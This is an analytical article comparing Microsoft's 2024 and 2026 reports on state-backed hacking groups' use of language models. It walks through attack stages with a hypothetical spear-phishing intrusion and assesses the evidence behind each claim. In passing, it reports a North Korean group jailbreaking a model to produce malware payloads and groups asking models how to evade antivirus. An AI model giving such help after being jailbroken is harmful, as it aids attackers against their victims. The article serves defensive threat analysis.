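# Microsoft's 2024 and 2026 reports on hackers' use of AI compared

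## What are the two reports, and who wrote them?

Microsoft published reports in 2024 and 2026 on how hackers use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, write prose and write code. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described five hacking groups trying out the models. In 2026, Microsoft described attackers using AI at every stage of an attack. The reports differ in more than their dates, so the contrast between them may not be due only to changes over those two years.

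The earlier report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, appeared on 14 February 2024. ("Threat actor" is the security term for a person or group that attacks computer systems.) Microsoft did the research with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which published a companion post the same day, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). All five groups covered were state-backed, meaning they work for a government or have ties to one. Microsoft's later report, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), appeared on 6 March 2026, with Microsoft Threat Intelligence as its only named author. This is the part of the company that tracks hacking groups. Microsoft (2023) described its staff as a mix of intelligence analysts, data scientists and people who test defences by attacking them, working alongside specialists in geopolitics and disinformation.

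In 2024 Microsoft concluded that attackers were using language models as "another productivity tool", and that neither it nor OpenAI had yet seen them produce particularly novel attack techniques. In 2026 Microsoft concluded that attackers were using AI throughout their attacks to work faster and at larger scale, while people still chose the targets and decided what to deploy.

In March 2026, Microsoft added a note at the top of the 2024 report's page that points to the new research. The two reports are organized differently, which makes them harder to compare directly. Microsoft arranged the 2024 report by group, with a short profile of each and a list of what that group had asked the models for. It arranged the 2026 report by stage of attack, and many of its entries concern "threat actors" in general, with no group named.

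### What such a report is made from

The US standards agency NIST defines a threat intelligence report as a prose document about attackers, their methods, and the systems and information they target. NIST (2017) uses "intelligence" to mean threat information that someone has gathered, analysed or interpreted to inform a decision. The intended reader is a defender deciding what to block next.

Both reports describe selected examples rather than a random sample of hackers, so they don't measure how many hackers use AI. Microsoft called its five profiles in 2024 a sample, chosen because they best represented the methods the industry needed to track. It was following more than 300 groups at the time, including 160 state groups and 50 ransomware groups, but it did not say how many of the others it had checked for AI use. In 2026 Microsoft warned that its examples did not cover every technique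 it had observed or every attacker using AI.

The evidence comes in several kinds, and they are not equally good for finding out about AI.

The 2024 research started with infrastructure, meaning the servers, web domains and network addresses that attackers work from. Once analysts have tied a server to a group, they can watch what else that group does with it. Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it had already attributed to known groups and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for the same groups on its own platform and closed the accounts it identified. Such user accounts are the most direct evidence of how hackers use AI, because the company that runs a model can see what a user asked it to do.

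Analysts have to infer more when they work from malware samples. Taking a program apart may reveal signs of how someone wrote it. In 2026 Microsoft judged some of one North Korean group's code to be AI-assisted, partly because it contained emoji and chatty comments. These suggest AI use, but a human programmer could also have typed them.

The largest source by volume is security data from customers. The methodology note in Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), a briefing that accompanied the first report, lists malicious email accounts, phishing emails, attackers' movements inside networks and the work of the company's incident response teams, along with 65 trillion security signals a day. By October 2025 the daily count had passed 100 trillion, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). These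 data are very good for detecting attacks but much weaker for determining whether AI was involved, because a fluent phishing email looks the same in a log whether a model or a person wrote it.

Microsoft also sells security products to the kind of people who read these reports. In 2024 it recommended its Copilot for Security to defenders, and in 2026 it followed its observations with pages of settings for its own security products. This is common in such reports and does not make the observations wrong, but it means Microsoft also had a commercial reason to write about AI threats.

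### Blizzards, typhoons and storms

The group names in both reports follow a weather-based system that Microsoft (2023) introduced in April 2023. The second word of a name indicates the group's country or motive. Blizzard stands for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea, while Tempest marks groups motivated by money. The first word distinguishes groups within the same family. Emerald Sleet and Jasper Sleet are both North Korean, but Microsoft treats them as separate groups because their methods, infrastructure or aims differ. Other security firms use their own names, so Microsoft keeps a conversion table. It lists Forest Blizzard as Fancy Bear or APT28, and Emerald Sleet as Kimsuky.

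When Microsoft's analysts find a cluster of activity that they cannot yet place, they label it with the word Storm and a four-digit number. Microsoft gives a group a full name only when it believes it understands the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motive, based on its own data, other firms' reporting or both. Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that figures prominently in the 2026 report, was previously Storm-1877. Some groups keep their number indefinitely. Microsoft sometimes identifies a numbered group's origin, and it lists Storm-0940 as Chinese.

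A name reflects analysts' judgement about which traces belong together, and they revise that judgement as they merge or promote clusters. So a name that appears only in the 2026 report may belong to a group that started using AI after the 2024 report, or to one that Microsoft had only just learned to recognise.

### The attack chain, with a stolen mailbox

Security analysts describe an intrusion as an attack chain, the sequence of stages from researching the target to using what the attackers stole. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version published by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, divides the chain into fifteen stages. Microsoft's 2026 report mostly uses MITRE's names for the stages.

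Suppose that a state-backed group wants to know what a small Norwegian institute for Arctic shipping is about to advise its government. The first stage is *reconnaissance*. The attackers read the institute's staff page, find the analyst who drafts the policy papers and note which conferences she goes to. The second is *resource development*, in which they prepare what the attack will need. They register a web domain one letter away from that of a real journal, copy the institute's sign-in page and obtain a piece of malware for later. The third stage is *initial access*. Posing as an invented editor, the attackers write to the analyst in Norwegian and ask her to review a manuscript. She follows the link and enters her password, which gives them access to her mailbox. The email is an example of *phishing*, a deceptive message meant to make someone reveal credentials or run malicious software.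 It is also *spear-phishing*, because it was written for one chosen person. The broader term is *social engineering*, which covers any way of getting in by fooling people.

The remaining steps are post-compromise, meaning they happen after the attackers have got in. The attackers set up a way to keep their access even if the analyst changes her password, which is *persistence*. They sign in only during her office hours to avoid standing out, which is *defence evasion*. (MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split that stage into stealth and defence impairment in April, a month after the second Microsoft report.) In *discovery*, they work out what the account can reach, such as shared folders, the staff directory and the name of the administrator. In *lateral movement*, they go from her mailbox to other systems. They email the director an attachment from the analyst's real address. When the director opens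 it, malware on the director's laptop starts receiving commands from the attackers' server, which is *command and control*.

Through *privilege escalation* they gain an administrator's rights, which give them access to the whole institute's mail. *Collection* means finding the draft advice among forty thousand messages, and *exfiltration* means copying it out. The last stage is *impact*, which MITRE defines as manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data. Microsoft used the word more broadly in 2026, to include what attackers do with stolen material, such as working out how large a ransom to demand. The group in this example might do none of these things and only read the material it stole.

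Some stages of an attack are harder than others. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a stage that seriously hinders attackers a bottleneck, and they focus their tests of AI models on bottlenecks because help there would change what attackers can do. Reading a staff page was already easy without AI. A group could use a language model at every stage of the Norwegian operation, save ten minutes at each, and be hardly more dangerous than before. "AI at every stage" therefore describes how widely attackers use AI, and showing how much it helps them requires separate evidence.

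### Acceleration, skill replacement and reliance

An attacker could use AI to write the letter from the invented editor in two ways. One who writes good Norwegian could have a model draft it in a minute and then tidy it up, instead of spending an hour writing it himself. This is acceleration, in which AI helps someone do faster what they could already do. Another attacker knows no Norwegian, and without the model she would have had to learn the language or hire someone who knew it. This is skill replacement. The two letters may be identical, and an analyst who receives one can't tell which kind of help the attacker had.

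Rodriguez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "throughput uplift", which means more and faster attacks, and "capability uplift", which means better skills that let more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Some cases involve both. If a mediocre programmer uses a model to get a script working in an afternoon instead of a week, the model has saved them time and also reduced how much they needed to know.

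Reliance is how much of a group's work depends on AI, not whether the group has ever used it. One way to gauge it is to consider what would happen if the group lost the model. The attacker with good Norwegian would go back to spending an hour on each letter. If he sends two a month, he would barely notice. But if his group has come to send five hundred a day, it would need more than sixty full-time writers it doesn't have, so it relies heavily on AI even though AI has replaced none of its skills. His colleague's group may rely on AI very little, even though the model gave her a language she lacks. If the institute was the group's only Norwegian target and all the others read English, the group would lose access to only one mailbox.

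Researchers have begun to measure separately whether AI helps people finish an attack and whether it helps them finish faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial at the research organisation RAND in which half of 157 participants had AI tools for a set of hacking challenges. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, against 5 points for technically trained participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and trained participants 1.4 times faster. Neither the speed differences nor, in general, the completion differences were statistically significant. The trial is therefore more useful here for its design than for its numbers, because a study that measures only completion or only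 speed can miss an effect on the other.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) also found, in discussions on underground cybercrime forums, that people were using AI without it replacing much skill. Those who benefited from AI coding tools were largely skilled already, and beginners had more use for ready-made scripts. The study covers ordinary cybercriminals, not state-backed groups, so it does not settle what is true of the groups in Microsoft's reports. But it does show why counting users is not enough to measure how much capability AI adds. In January 2024, a month before the first Microsoft report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged AI's impact on the threat to be uneven both in attackers' use of it and in the capability it added, which allows for the same distinction.

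Microsoft did not separate acceleration from skill replacement. In 2026 it wrote that AI reduces "the time and expertise required" for post-compromise work, which combines the two. The 2026 report does distinguish AI as an "accelerator" from AI as a "weapon", but an accelerator in Microsoft's sense can either save an expert's time or replace a missing expert. Neither report gives a figure for reliance on AI, so readers have to infer it from the individual cases.

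## What did Microsoft and OpenAI find in February 2024?

Microsoft and OpenAI found five state-backed groups using language models for fairly routine work, such as looking things up, translating, drafting messages and fixing short programs. Some of this work plainly served espionage, but neither company had seen a significant attack that used the models. OpenAI judged that the models added little to what attackers could already do without AI.

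The companies started from infrastructure that Microsoft had already tied to the groups, rather than from suspicious prompts, so they knew who was asking. This mattered because most of the questions would have looked harmless coming from anyone else. Many students ask a chatbot how to write a regular expression (a pattern for finding text), but an analyst who sees a Russian military intelligence unit ask the same thing learns a little about how that unit works. This method only finds groups that Microsoft is already tracking.

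Neither company published the prompts, the models' answers or the number of accounts that OpenAI closed. The profiles describe only the kinds of requests each group made, so a group that asked one question about antivirus software would look the same as one that asked a thousand.

### What each group asked for

Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, has been very active against organisations connected with the war in Ukraine. The group asked the models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft thought these questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, so the group may have been doing research for the army rather than preparing to hack anyone. It also wanted help with basic scripts (short programs that automate a task), such as ones for handling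 files and selecting data. Microsoft thought the group was exploring what the new technology could do.

The requests from Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, fitted an operation that was already under way. The group had been posing as universities and non-governmental organisations and emailing experts on North Korea, hoping they would reply with their views on foreign policy. This kind of espionage can work without malware, since the experts send the information themselves. The group used the models to find think tanks, government bodies and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear weapons, and to draft text that was probably for such emails. It also asked about publicly known software flaws, including Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool, and for help with basic scripting and troubleshooting. Microsoft returned to Emerald Sleet's case in its 2026 report.

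Crimson Sandstorm is an Iranian group that Microsoft connects to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Since at least 2017 it has attacked defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology organisations, often with malware that it builds on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. The group used the models to write phishing emails. One posed as a message from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. The group also asked for help with .NET programming and for short pieces of code, including some that would send information from a computer by email. Researchers had already found that some of the group's malware received commands by email, so this request was close to what it could already do. Finally, the group asked how to avoid detection on computers it had broken into, for instance by disabling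 antivirus software.

Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, has focused on targets in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal. It asked the models about particular technologies and vulnerabilities and widely available security tools. It also used them to write and improve scripts, and to help with translations and messages that were probably for its targets. Microsoft also recorded requests about advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which are typical of hackers who have already broken in. OpenAI did not mention these requests in its summary of the group, but it reported that the group had researched various companies.

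Salmon Typhoon, the other Chinese group, has a history of attacking US defence contractors, government agencies and organisations that work on cryptography. Throughout 2023 it used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, regional politics and other hacking groups. Microsoft thought the group was testing how good the models were as a source on sensitive topics. The group also used them to translate technical papers and look into ways of concealing activity on a computer.

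Microsoft reported only one refusal. A model helped Salmon Typhoon find and fix errors in its code, but refused to help the group develop code that looked malicious. Microsoft did not describe the request further or say whether the group tried rewording it. It also did not say whether Crimson Sandstorm got useful answers about antivirus software. The refusal therefore shows that the safeguards worked at least once, when the purpose of the request was apparently visible. Malicious intent is much harder to detect when a request looks like ordinary debugging.

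### The technique labels

Microsoft sorted the requests under labels such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" (LLM stands for large language model). Across the five profiles, it applied a label to a group seventeen times. An appendix lists nine labels that Microsoft offered to the security industry as a common vocabulary. The table combines the labels from the profiles and the appendix, in shortened form.

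| Label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | Groups | In the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | Yes |
| Social engineering | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | Yes |
| Operational commands | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | No |
| Vulnerability research | | ✓ | | | | 1 | Yes |
| Evasion of anomaly detection | | | ✓ | | | 1 | Yes |
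| Technical translation | | | | | ✓ | 1 | No |
| Development | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Payload crafting | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Security feature bypass | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Resource development | | | | | | 0 | Yes |

Scripting, reconnaissance and social engineering account for twelve of the seventeen pairings. The appendix does not match the profiles, although Microsoft described it as a full list that included the techniques from its investigations. It omits two labels used in the profiles, operational commands and technical translation, and includes four that have no named case. Microsoft explained that it had also drawn on "other potential misuse of AI", so those four may reflect what its analysts expected more than what they had seen. One of them is payload crafting, which means work on the part of an attack that does the harm. A case of it in a later report would be new evidence for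 a category Microsoft had already listed.

The number of labels is a poor measure of what the groups did, because the categories overlap. Charcoal Typhoon used the models to support "tooling development", and Crimson Sandstorm used them for .NET development. Both uses could have been labeled "LLM-aided development", which covers work on tools and programs of any kind, but Microsoft did not apply that label to either group.

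The definitions are also loose. The appendix defines reconnaissance as gathering intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities. That fits Charcoal Typhoon well enough, but Emerald Sleet was looking for people and Salmon Typhoon was reading about geopolitics. The definition of social engineering repeats Charcoal Typhoon's entry word for word, which suggests that Microsoft wrote at least part of its vocabulary to fit these cases.

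The labels also don't correspond neatly to stages of the attack chain. Scripting could belong to almost any stage. Crimson Sandstorm wanted code to run tasks when a user signed in, which might have served persistence, and code to email information out, which might have served exfiltration. Microsoft labelled both as scripting. Before the 2024 report, three of the five groups (Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon) had already asked language models about things that are mainly useful after a break-in, though nobody showed that they used the answers in a live attack.

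### Two different verdicts

Microsoft described AI as a productivity tool and found no particularly novel techniques. It wrote that it and OpenAI had not identified significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely", which leaves out any other models the groups could have been using. Microsoft called what it had seen "early-stage, incremental moves" and said it was publishing them so that defenders would know about them.

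Microsoft was less restrained in the report's opening, where it wrote that attacks had grown in speed, scale and sophistication over the previous year, alongside the rapid development of AI. Both may be true, but the five profiles don't show that AI caused the growth. Microsoft also said the research covered prompt injection, which means inserting instructions for a model into the text it is given to process, but none of the profiles contains a case of it.

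Microsoft's conclusion was about what attackers had done. OpenAI made a claim about what its models could do for attackers, saying they offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". The five cases alone could not establish this, because a group that asks for basic scripts does not test whether the model could do something much harder.

OpenAI therefore pointed to earlier tests it had run with outside security experts to see how much GPT-4 would help an attacker. The tests showed that GPT-4 added little to what an attacker could already do with publicly available tools that don't use AI. They are better evidence about capability than the five cases, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result applies to GPT-4, not to later models.

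The term "productivity tool" suggests that AI sped up work the hackers could already do, and for some requests it probably did. Forest Blizzard's unit, for example, presumably had people who could write a script for handling files. For other requests, such as Charcoal Typhoon's translations, Microsoft gave too little information to rule out that AI supplied skills the hackers lacked.

OpenAI closed the accounts it had found for all five groups, and their later activity could have given some evidence of how much they relied on the models. A drop in a group's phishing would have suggested that it depended on them, while no change would have meant that it either didn't need them or had found another supplier. Neither company's post covered what the groups did next.

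### Microsoft's four principles

In the same report, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with attackers who use AI. They apply to state-backed groups, what Microsoft calls "advanced persistent manipulators", and the criminal syndicates it tracks.

Under the first principle, if Microsoft detects one of these attackers using its own AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts, ending the service or limiting access. Under the second, if the attacker is using another company's AI, Microsoft will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and apply its own rules. Under the third, Microsoft will regularly exchange information with others about attackers' use of AI. Under the fourth, it promises to tell the public what it has done under the principles, including the "nature and extent" of the use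 it has detected within its systems.

The five cases more or less demonstrated the second principle, with OpenAI as the company that Microsoft notified. OpenAI made very similar commitments in its companion post. It promised to disrupt such users, exchange information with other companies and report to the public, and added that it would use what it learned from these cases to improve its safeguards. It also admitted that it would not be able to stop all misuse.

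These promises leave a lot to the companies' discretion. Microsoft's principles apply to attackers it has identified, so they don't cover an unknown person who asks a Microsoft model for help with malware, although other terms of use may. Microsoft promised to inform the public "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when warranted". Microsoft also promised to report the extent of attackers' AI use, but its first report contained no figures. Outsiders' knowledge of how these models are misused therefore depends heavily on what the companies decide to publish.

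### What became of the labels

Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add its labels to one of MITRE's two public catalogues. ATT&CK lists the techniques that attackers use against computer systems in general, while ATLAS covers threats to AI systems. It was not obvious which catalogue suited the labels. Three months earlier, MITRE (2023) had announced joint work with Microsoft on ATLAS, but that work dealt with weaknesses in systems built on generative AI, whereas the five groups were using AI to help them attack ordinary targets.

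Within four weeks, on 11 March 2024, MITRE created an ATT&CK entry called "Artificial Intelligence", which cites both Microsoft's report and OpenAI's post. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a security firm's copy of the entry, shows that MITRE condensed the labels into a single description, with reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering, vulnerability research and payloads as examples. MITRE placed the entry under resource development because it treats the technique as obtaining access to an AI tool. ATT&CK's next release came out on 23 April 2024, according to MITRE. ATLAS has a similar entry, MITRE's *Generative AI*, which includes attackers who run open models on their own machines.

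Two of the uses got their own ATT&CK entries only in 2026. The closest match to "LLM-informed reconnaissance" is MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), which dates from 25 March, less than three weeks after Microsoft's second report. One of its two examples is the search for think tanks and experts by Emerald Sleet, listed there as Kimsuky. The examples don't include Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon, though Microsoft had reported LLM-informed reconnaissance by all three. On the same day, MITRE added an entry for written content to its *Generate Content* (2026). The new entry covers phishing lures and the use of AI to translate them. It resembles "LLM-supported social engineering" but applies equally to text that a person writes without AI.

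MITRE adopted much of the substance of Microsoft's labels but mostly not the scheme behind them. Microsoft named the tool in every category, with terms such as "LLM-enhanced" and "LLM-assisted". MITRE mostly classifies what the attacker does, so a phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it. That suits defenders, who usually can't tell which, but it means nobody can use the catalogue to count how often attackers used AI. Microsoft's categories are most visible in MITRE's page on Kimsuky, in the copy kept by Y-Security (2019) and updated since. It lists vulnerability research, scripting, social engineering and reconnaissance, the same four as in Microsoft's profile and in the same order.

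MITRE added more AI-related techniques in October 2026. Rees marks two forms of prompt injection as new in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, and neither was among Microsoft's labels.

A study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some support to MITRE's approach. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified the actions of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted an existing ATT&CK category, though they had picked accounts with enough detail to classify. They found no category for AI that links the steps of an attack and decides what to do next without a person, and they reported that they were discussing this gap with MITRE. Microsoft's 2024 labels do not cover it either. In all five of Microsoft's profiles, people sent requests to a model and decided for themselves what to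 do with the answers.

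## What did the March 2026 report add at each stage of an attack?

The March 2026 report covered far more stages of an attack than the 2024 report did, but its evidence for the later stages was less specific. Microsoft often described how particular groups, all of them North Korean, had used AI in the work that comes before a break-in. It also described uses of AI in seven stages after a break-in, but without naming a group or citing a case.

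Claims about a named group are easier to check because other security firms follow the same groups under their own names and can look for the same behaviour. Where Microsoft wrote only that "threat actors" do something, readers can't tell whether it saw one gang try it once or dozens of groups do it every day. In one place, Microsoft relied on what other researchers had published.

Microsoft's 2024 research was about language models, while the 2026 report also covers software that alters photos, changes voices or invents domain names. If the 2024 report doesn't mention a use, attackers may already have been using AI that way, and Microsoft may not have been looking for it.

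### Reconnaissance

In 2024, reconnaissance mostly meant reading about targets and topics of interest, such as satellites and experts on North Korea. Microsoft mentioned none of this under reconnaissance in 2026, and instead described attackers who prepare fake job applicants, choose tools and study software flaws. Spies are unlikely to have stopped asking chatbots about foreign policy, so Microsoft probably just chose different examples.

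The 2026 report added fake job applicants. Microsoft reported that North Korean groups use AI to study job postings, pick out the skills and certificates that employers want, and learn which tools people in an industry use, so that an invented candidate will fit the role. It named three groups: Jasper Sleet, which places North Korean IT workers in foreign companies under false identities; Coral Sleet, which hacks for money; and Sapphire Sleet, which Microsoft (2024) had described as using social engineering to steal cryptocurrency. The evidence is much better for Jasper Sleet than for Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft described some of what Jasper Sleet asked AI for, such as lists of names that would suit a chosen nationality, but it mentioned Sapphire Sleet only once, in a list of groups that often use job interviews or financial opportunities as bait.

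Microsoft also wrote that attackers ask AI how to get past security software and ask it to recommend remote-access tools, software for disguising code, and cloud services for controlling infected computers. The 2026 report did not name any attackers here, but two groups in the 2024 report had made similar requests. Charcoal Typhoon wanted to understand common security tools, and Crimson Sandstorm wanted to disable antivirus software.

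### An example from 2024

The only named example of vulnerability research in the 2026 report is more than two years old. Microsoft wrote that, working with OpenAI, it had observed Emerald Sleet using language models to research publicly reported flaws such as CVE-2022-30190. This flaw is Follina, the Windows flaw in Microsoft's 2024 profile of the group, and the wording is nearly the same. Microsoft did not date the observation or use the name Follina, so a reader who did not know the 2024 report could easily take it for a new finding.

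At least one news site misdated Microsoft's observation about a North Korean group and a 2022 flaw. *AI Agents Now Utilized in Cyberattack Infrastructure Management* (Apostol, 2026), published three days after the March 2026 report, dated the observation to "last month". Microsoft had published it in February 2024, when OpenAI had already closed the group's accounts. Apostol may have mixed up the two Februaries, since the article's next sentence is about a Google report from February 2026. The mistake makes the observation look like a sign of what North Korean hackers had just started doing.

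On 11 March, on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast, host Sherrod DeGrippo asked whether North Korean groups were using AI for vulnerability research. Greg Schlomer, one of the analysts behind the report, replied, "I don't know that we've seen that specifically." DeGrippo had just mentioned a North Korean group that combined two flaws in Chromium, the software underlying several web browsers, so Schlomer may have been thinking about finding new flaws, which is much harder than reading up on known ones. Neither of Microsoft's two reports describes a named group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw.

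### Infrastructure and look-alike domains

In 2024 Microsoft had a label for AI advice on resource development but gave no example of it. In 2026 it described attackers using AI to invent domain names and to set up servers and websites.

The domain names are look-alikes, such as the fake journal address in the Norwegian example. Microsoft wrote that attackers have produced such names with *generative adversarial networks*, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, produces domain names, and the other, the discriminator, learns from a large collection of real names to distinguish them from the generated ones. Training adjusts the generator when its fakes are detected and the discriminator when it misses one. After many rounds, the generator can produce large numbers of new names that follow the usual patterns of company addresses. An attacker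 can then switch to a new address whenever defenders block the old one, and filters that look for familiar patterns are less likely to catch it.

Microsoft explained the method well but gave very little evidence of its use. It named no group, gave no example of a domain and did not say how many it had found. Attackers were also generating look-alike names in bulk before 2026. In a four-week trial of a detection system, *PhishReplicant* (2023) found 3,498 generated look-alike domains that attackers had registered, and 2,821 of them became phishing sites within a month of detection. A domain name does not show which software generated it, and a short script that swaps letters can also produce plausible names. Microsoft would have needed other evidence, such as a copy of the attackers' tools, to know that they had used paired neural networks, and it did not say what evidence it had.

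For servers, Microsoft listed AI help with configuring the proxies and encrypted tunnels that hide where an attacker's commands come from, and with troubleshooting setups. It wrote that this lowers the technical barrier for less sophisticated attackers. Its example is Coral Sleet, which used "development platforms" to quickly set up and manage convincing websites for its operations. Microsoft didn't say there that these platforms used AI, but elsewhere in the report it wrote that Coral Sleet had used AI agents (models connected to tools that carry out a series of steps) to help create fake company websites and set up servers.

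### Social engineering

The 2024 report has better evidence on phishing because it names three groups and describes two of the lures. The 2026 report lists a wider range of uses. Attackers wrote fluently in several languages, imitated companies' internal messages and adapted each email to the recipient's job title or recent activity. But the report names no group for any of these. On Microsoft's podcast, the phishing example was again Emerald Sleet, and DeGrippo referred listeners to what the company had already published about it. Her description of the group matches the 2024 profile.

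One of the few figures on how much AI helps attackers comes from Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), a follow-up post from the RSAC security conference. It reports click rates of 54% for phishing with AI and about 12% for more traditional campaigns. Microsoft called this a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, so the increase is 350%. The post contains no information about who sent the messages, how many people received them or whether the two kinds of campaign had similar targets. AI may well make phishing more effective, but this comparison can't show by how much.

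Later figures on successful attacks are also hard to interpret. Citing Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report*, Coker (2026) reported in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* that the share of incidents that began with phishing had grown from 7% to 23%, and suggested that AI-written messages were part of the reason. Over the same period, the share that began with social engineering fell from 15% to 7%. Microsoft must have counted the two separately, and their combined share rose only from 22% to 30%. Some of the growth in phishing may therefore come from how analysts sorted the incidents.

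The 2026 report adds more on fake identities. Microsoft reported that Jasper Sleet put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents with an app called Faceswap, disguised their accents in job interviews, and used AI to help them keep up at work once hired. None of this was in the 2024 report, but Microsoft had already described the altered documents in an earlier post, *Jasper Sleet*. That description was based on a collection of files the company found in October 2024, eight months after the first report. In 2026 Microsoft also listed cloned voices of executives and live deepfake video, but did not say who had used them.

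A hired worker already has access to the company's systems, so in one sense Jasper Sleet is a named example of a group using AI after entry. Microsoft discussed this under "operational persistence", separately from its seven post-compromise stages. Its examples are all about keeping the job, such as replying to colleagues, translating documents and doing assigned work. They don't involve breaking into other parts of the network.

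### Malware development

In 2024 the five groups mostly asked for short scripts, corrections and snippets of code. In 2026 Microsoft reported that Coral Sleet had used AI coding tools to write and rewrite parts of its malware. The group had also created new payloads by jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to produce output that its safeguards should block. Microsoft had no named case of payload crafting in 2024. It still described people as directing the work, with AI reducing the effort needed to fix errors and adapt code to new systems.

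Microsoft also discussed malware that contacts a language model while running, for instance to write a new script on the infected computer. Microsoft relied on other researchers' "public reporting" for this and did not name the malware. It called these efforts "experimental and uneven".

### After the break-in

Suppose the attackers in the Norwegian example have the analyst's password and are inside the institute's systems. For discovery, according to Microsoft, attackers have AI summarise logs, settings and folder lists and point out which machines and accounts matter most. For lateral movement, they use it to work out which systems trust one another and which to try next. Microsoft specified that AI speeds up these decisions but does not carry out the movement itself. For persistence, they ask it which ways of keeping access suit the victim's software and are least likely to set off an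 alert. For privilege escalation, they have it review account permissions and interpret error messages from failed attempts.

AI might help these attackers most with collection, because the draft advice they want is somewhere among forty thousand messages. Microsoft wrote that attackers use AI to turn a general aim into a search query and to summarise large numbers of files and emails. This would save time for attackers who don't read Norwegian and also let them understand the messages. For exfiltration, AI helps them pick out the most valuable material, so they copy less and attract less attention. Microsoft listed four uses under impact: judging how sensitive the stolen data is, deciding how much ransom to demand, writing the ransom note and running chatbots that deal with the victim.

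All of this is plausible, but Microsoft named no group, victim, malware or date for these seven stages. It repeatedly used the word "observed" in describing the earlier stages but never used it for these. Someone who had never seen an attack could have written much the same list by thinking about what language models are good at.

Microsoft's incident response teams work in networks that attackers have broken into, so they may have seen cases that the company left out to protect customers or to avoid revealing how it detects attackers. But this kind of AI use is also hard to see from a victim's network. An attacker can copy an error message, ask a model about it on another computer and then type in the suggested command, so the victim's logs would show only the command.

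The 2024 report was more specific on this point because Microsoft knew which groups had made the requests. It classified requests from two Chinese groups under operational commands. Charcoal Typhoon wanted deeper access to systems, and Salmon Typhoon was interested in particular file types. Neither group appears in the 2026 report.

### The stages side by side

The table compares the uses of AI in Microsoft's 2026 report with those in its 2024 report. "Possibly" means that a group made a request that would fit the stage, but Microsoft did not assign the request to that stage.

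| Stage or use | What AI is reported to do in 2026 | In the 2024 report? | Support in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before entry** | | | |
| Vulnerability research | Explain known flaws and ways to exploit them | Yes (Emerald Sleet) | Emerald Sleet, repeated from 2024 |
| Tool research | Recommend tools, cloud services and ways past security software | Partly (Charcoal Typhoon, Crimson Sandstorm) | No group named |
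| Persona research | Study job postings to design a fake applicant | No | Jasper Sleet, Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Look-alike domains | Invent convincing domain names in bulk | No | No group named |
| Servers and websites | Set up, debug and replace them | Partly (Crimson Sandstorm's web code) | Coral Sleet |
| Phishing messages | Write, translate and personalise them | Yes (three groups) | No group named |
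| Fake identities | Alter photos, documents and voices | No | Jasper Sleet |
| Malware development | Write, fix and rewrite code | Partly (scripts and snippets) | Coral Sleet |
| **With a job at the victim company** | | | |
| Staying employed | Write messages and help with assigned work | No | Jasper Sleet |
| **Post-compromise** | | | |
| Discovery | Pick out important machines and accounts | No clear case | No group named |
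| Lateral movement | Suggest which system to try next | No clear case | No group named |
| Persistence | Suggest ways to keep access | Possibly (Crimson Sandstorm) | No group named |
| Privilege escalation | Analyse permissions and failed attempts | Possibly (Charcoal Typhoon) | No group named |
| Collection | Search and summarise files and emails | Possibly (Salmon Typhoon) | No group named |
| Exfiltration | Choose what to copy and how to hide it | Possibly (Crimson Sandstorm) | No group named |
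| Impact | Set ransoms and communicate with victims | No | No group named |
| **While malware is running** | | | |
| AI-enabled malware | Write or change code during an attack | No | Outside reporting only |

Microsoft named a group for six of the first nine uses in the table and for none of the seven post-compromise stages. One of the six is the old Emerald Sleet example. Almost all the examples for the other five involve Jasper Sleet or Coral Sleet.

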